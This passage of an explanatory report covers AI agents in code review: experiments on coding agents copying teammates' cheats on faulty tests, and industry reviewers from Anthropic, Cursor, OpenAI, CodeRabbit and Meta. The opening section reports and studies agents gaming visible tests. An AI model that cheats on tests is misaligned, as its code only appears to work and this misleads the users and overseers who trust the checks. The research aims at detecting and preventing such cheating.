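Those two groups were not randomly assigned, and some problems may have led every agent that worked on them to consider cheating. Experiments with planted records avoid this difficulty. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

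Luna's starting rate of 44 percent is much higher than the 7 percent for agents working alone, probably because of the instructions. In another experiment, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents with an empty team record who were not told this cheated in 4 of 68.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and the evidence supports both. The label may act as permission, or the cheat may show agents a method that works. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so approval mattered. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which fits the second explanation because a rejected program still shows how to pass the test.

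Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat and its label also cheated. The experiment had no matching group of agents who saw no cheat, so it is unclear how many of the 59 would have cheated anyway. In such groups elsewhere, the cheating rate ranged from zero to 44 percent.

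Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record already marked it as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Agents continued cheating on new problems only in some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 percent of the rest,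 but none cheated on the second.

### Checkers that see their peers' work

Vaid's agents wrote programs, so applying the results to testers and reviewers requires some inference. A tester that sees the system accept a teammate's weak tests could likewise conclude that weak tests are good enough. A reviewer that sees three approvals may be learning mainly what the team tolerates, and less about the program itself.

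It therefore makes sense to record each checker's verdict before showing it anyone else's. Labels could also be more specific, such as "passed the visible tests" instead of "accepted", which suggests that the work met the user's request. Vaid recommends accepting a program only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and getting warnings to the team before that decision.

Labelling a program as rejected may not be enough to stop other agents from copying it. The agent that wrote it has to know what was wrong, but the others may not need to see it. Hiding it from them would remove an example to copy, though it could also hide a useful lesson about a real bug. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading.

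## Code review by agents in everyday use

Companies now run agent reviewers on real pull requests, which have no planted bugs or list of known bugs to score the reviews against. The systems combine findings in different ways, and their makers judge them mostly by how developers respond.

### Searching in parallel, then checking

Anthropic released Code Review, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code, in March 2026. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the alleged bugs against the code's actual behaviour, much as OSVerify validates alleged errors in a proof one at a time. The system removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts comments on the relevant lines. A review takes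 about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

These steps are nearly the same as those for merging the two critiques of the trimmed-mean function. Because the agents look for different things, it would make little sense to require two of them to report the same bug. The verification step has to remove the false alarms instead.

Code Review's findings are only advice, and it never approves or blocks a pull request, even if the review crashes or runs out of time. A team that wants a veto can write a script that blocks the merge based on the number of important findings. Teams can also give the reviewers written rules. For example, a rule can limit minor comments or, like Qiu and Gill's, require reviewers to cite a file and line for any claim about what the code does.

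Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to one of the company's own services that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The engineer fixed the problem before merging and said they would not have noticed it alone. While reviewing code in the storage software TrueNAS, the agents found an older bug in adjacent code that erased stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised.

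### From eight passes to one agent

Cursor, which makes a code editor, released its code reviewer Bugbot in July 2025. The first version ran eight passes over each pull request, as Kaplan explains in *Building a better Bugbot*. Each pass received the parts of the change in a different order, which nudged the model towards different lines of reasoning. The system grouped similar findings and dropped any that only one pass had reported. Kaplan calls this majority voting, though two passes out of eight were apparently enough to keep a finding. A validator model then checked the remaining findings for false alarms.

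In autumn 2025, Cursor replaced the fixed sequence with a single agent that can call tools and decide where to look more closely. Kaplan reports that this brought larger gains than any other change. The old version had needed prompts to limit false alarms, but the new agent was too cautious, so the developers told it to investigate every suspicious pattern.

By January 2026, Bugbot was reporting 0.7 bugs per run, up from 0.4, and developers were fixing over 70 percent of them, up from 52 percent. This raised the number of fixed bugs per pull request from about 0.2 to about 0.5. Cursor made these gains across 40 major experiments in which it also tried different models and prompts, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping the vote.

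### How OpenAI weighs missed bugs against false alarms

OpenAI's reviewer is also a single agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that most earlier reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how a change affects the rest of the program. When they let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further.

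Any given reviewer still faces a trade between recall, the share of real bugs it reports, and precision, the share of its comments that are right. If developers tell it to report everything it suspects, recall rises and precision falls. OpenAI chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its aim is to post the findings that maximise

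$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further damage from a wrong one. Writing $p$ for the chance that a finding is correct, the total is positive when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}.$$

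Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A bug that would lose someone an hour later is worth reporting if it is at least 23 percent likely to be real (15/65). A flaw that would lose them 12 minutes has to be at least 88 percent likely (15/17). A typo that would lose them 5 minutes is never worth reporting, because checking the comment takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues similarly doubt that a reviewer should point out a typo in a personal research notebook.

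In this calculation, a missed bug is a lost saving. The more a fix could save, the less certain the reviewer needs to be before commenting, so it should comment more readily on a payment system than on a prototype. Developers can use written instructions to make OpenAI's reviewer comment more or less readily. When OpenAI trains models to write code, the automated checks can flag more doubtful findings because no developer has to read the false alarms.

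It is hard to tell whether a review comment is correct. Trębacz said in a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that even experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments struggled to judge them because they did not maintain the code. She once dismissed a comment on her own code and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

### Two models and one research report

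Microsoft applies review to documents in Researcher, an agent in its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes two ways of combining OpenAI's GPT with Anthropic's Claude. In Critique mode, GPT writes the report and Claude then goes over it to improve its structure and completeness. In Model Council mode, both models write a full report, and the system adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. The reader can still consult both reports and makes the final decision.

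*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), Microsoft's announcement, reports a result for Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than a Perplexity product, the best system in the original DRACO paper. The two products differ in many ways, so the difference doesn't show how much Claude's second pass added.

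### What the companies count

Anthropic reports that 54 percent of its own pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16 percent before it used Code Review. The figure counts comments whether or not they are correct, so a reviewer that posted a false alarm on every pull request would score 100 percent. The pull requests may also have changed, since Anthropic's engineers were producing three times as much code as a year earlier. Longer changes attract more comments. Code Review found something in 84 percent of changes of over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31 percent of changes of under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

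Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. This could mean nearly all the findings were right, or that few engineers marked the wrong ones. Anthropic does not report how many findings the engineers rated.

OpenAI counts how often a comment leads the author to change the code, which happened 52.7 percent of the time. This test is stricter because a correct comment counts against the reviewer if the author ignores it. But an author can also follow bad advice and break working code, so this figure can't be used as the fix rate in the fix-and-break rule.

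Authors acted on 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53 percent of its comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on code from its own model. However, these figures leave out bugs that both the writer and the reviewer miss, because those bugs get no comment. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer caught fewer bugs when its thinking time was cut, and the number fell faster on Codex's code than on human code.

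### What developers tell CodeRabbit

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), from the University of Melbourne and Monash University, found less favorable results for CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, published in July, they studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 open-source projects, from the tool's release in September 2023 to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4 percent of the comments, discussed 7.3 percent with colleagues and rejected 56.3 percent.

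These percentages cover only comments that received a reply. CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments on lines of code in these projects, and developers replied to 31,073 of them, or 9.3 percent. The results therefore omit developers who fixed a bug or ignored a false alarm without replying. The acceptance rate across all comments would be 3.4 percent if developers had accepted none of the unanswered ones, and 94 percent if they had accepted all of them.

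GPT-5.1 labelled nearly all the replies, after its labels matched the researchers' reasonably well on a sample of 297. Its instructions may have inflated the number of rejections, because it was told to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed, showed an intention to act or called in another person. A neutral question to CodeRabbit would therefore have counted as a rejection.

A rejected comment isn't necessarily wrong either. Here is why developers rejected them:

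| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The alleged problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that the prototype did not need any yet. In another, it flagged an endless loop that the server already prevented. About 24 percent of the comments with replies described problems that did not exist, which is less than half the reported rejection rate. The acceptance rate also rose by about half a percentage point a month, or 12.5 points over the period.

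Lin and colleagues then trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a system could hide them. The best model reached an F1 of 76 percent. If 56.3 percent of comments are rejected, a program that always predicts rejection scores 72 percent. About a third of the comments that the best model would have hidden had not been rejected.

### The same reviewer on four scales

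A hypothetical review agent leaves 100 comments. Developers change the code after 50 of them, mark 1 as incorrect, and reply to 10, accepting 4 and rejecting 6. The agent's maker could truthfully report that half its comments lead to changes or that developers dispute only 1 percent of them, while a study of the replies would show a 60 percent rejection rate.

The measures differ most in how they treat silence:

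| Source | Event counted | Result | A comment that nobody acts on or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An engineer marks a finding as incorrect | Under 1% | Helps the reviewer |
| OpenAI | The author changes the code | 52.7% | Hurts the reviewer |
| Cursor | The author fixes the bug before merging | Over 70% | Hurts the reviewer |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | Left out |

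Cursor has measured several products the same way. For *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao), the company took review comments from public projects and had a language model judge whether the code's author had addressed each one by the time the code was merged.

| Product | Comments resolved | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Bugbot | 78.13% | 50,310 |
| Greptile | 63.49% | 11,419 |
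| CodeRabbit | 48.96% | 33,487 |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 24,336 |
| OpenAI Codex | 45.07% | 19,384 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 30.93% | 21,031 |

CodeRabbit does better here than in the study of replies, and Codex does worse than in OpenAI's own report. These differences are not surprising, because the sources cover different events and projects.

The ranking deserves some caution because Cursor compared itself with its competitors on a measure it had spent months tuning Bugbot to improve. The products also reviewed different pull requests, and their customers may differ in how readily they act on comments. A reviewer can raise its rate by reporting only obvious bugs, and the comparison doesn't include how many bugs each product found. Zhao treats unresolved comments as false positives, but in the CodeRabbit study, 42 percent of rejected suggestions were valid ones that the developer didn't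 want.

### Agents reviewing agents' pull requests

Agents now both write and review some pull requests. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, looked for such cases in public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026. They identified agents by traces such as a line crediting Claude as co-author or an account that belongs to a vendor. Of 2.83 million pull requests by agents, 248,641 (8.8 percent) had at least one review by an agent. The number of these agent-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

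The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (some pull requests had both). Copilot did most of the reviews of its own work, while other companies' products reviewed nearly everything by Claude Code and Cursor. Two different products may still run on the same model.

One might expect a product to go easy on its own code. The average number of comments per pull request points the other way for three of the four reviewers with enough data:

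| Reviewer | On its own product's code | On other products' code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The higher averages come mainly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not match the two groups for size, language or project, or check whether the comments were right. A reviewer could leave more comments on its own product's code and still miss important bugs.

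The same problem affects their comparison of the agents that wrote the pull requests. CodeRabbit labelled 35.0 percent of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring, compared with 10.5 percent on Copilot's. The two agents may write different kinds of code, or people may give them different tasks.

The study's records covered only reviews by agents, so people may also have reviewed some of these pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews by both agents and people in popular repositories. About 61 percent of the agents' pull requests there had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 that had one, agents alone reviewed 59 percent, people alone reviewed 10 percent, and both reviewed the rest. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so people may have read some of the pull requests that had no recorded review.

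*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Conversations in which a person reviewed another person's code led to related changes more often than those involving an agent. Human reviewers may write better comments, but developers may also find it easier to ignore a program than a colleague.

### Merging without a human reviewer

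Meta lets an automated system approve and merge some code changes, not just give advice on them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). "Diff" is Meta's term for a proposed change. Meta built RADAR because the number of changes per developer had risen by 51 percent in a year, mostly due to AI agents, and reviewers were falling behind.

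A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks in turn:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting, and sources of changes that Meta has not approved.
2. A machine-learning model estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident. Trusted sources qualify if the change is among the safest 50 percent, and others if it is among the safest 20 percent.
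3. A language model reads the code. It must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and find no sign of risk.

If the change passes, RADAR merges it after a delay in which a person can still object. If it fails any check, it goes to a human reviewer, so a false rejection leads only to an ordinary review. The default is stricter for changes written by people, where only the safest 5 percent qualify. A person reviews some of those after they merge, and the others need no human review.

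RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Unlike acceptance rates, these figures measure what happened after the merge. But RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble regardless of who reviewed them.

The risk model's performance shows how much this selection could matter. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10 percent of changes account for 60 percent of those that cause incidents, and the other 90 percent account for the remaining 40 percent. A change in the risky group is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it (60/10 divided by 40/90), before accounting for any difference in how the two groups are reviewed. RADAR's rules and language model narrow the selection further, so the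 low incident rate is good evidence that Meta can identify safe changes, but not that the agent reviews them as well as a person would.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31 percent, but the paper doesn't give the earlier rate or a separate incident rate for the newly eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that the median time to close a change fell by over 330 percent, although no duration can fall by more than 100 percent. They presumably mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. The time spent in review fell by 35 percent.

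Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In March, it described approving a pull request as a decision for people. By October, the Claude Code team was looking for the least human review time that would not increase reversals or incidents, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) describes the process as layers of automated checks and AI reviews, with human approval that depends on risk. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents for reviewing pull requests on GitHub.

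### The bugs that got through

Review comments don't show which bugs the reviewer missed. Anthropic documented one such bug in its own product in April 2026. Claude Code keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, and engineers meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The program cleared it again at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

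Since no reviewer had commented on the bug, it could not affect the share of findings marked incorrect. Anthropic later reran Code Review on the pull requests that caused the bug, with access to the other repositories it needed. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for the newer model, but the test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the model also raised.

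Companies have some information about the bugs their review agents miss. Bugbot learns from problems that it overlooked and human reviewers pointed out. OpenAI says fewer merged pull requests now need subsequent bug fixes, though it gives no figures. Such a decline could also come from improvements in code-writing models over the same period.

A company could separate these effects by running its reviewer on every pull request but showing the comments to only a random half of the authors. Some authors in the other half would fix the same problems anyway, and the company should not credit the reviewer with those fixes. It could then compare later bugs, reversals and incidents between the two halves. None of the figures above comes from an experiment like this.
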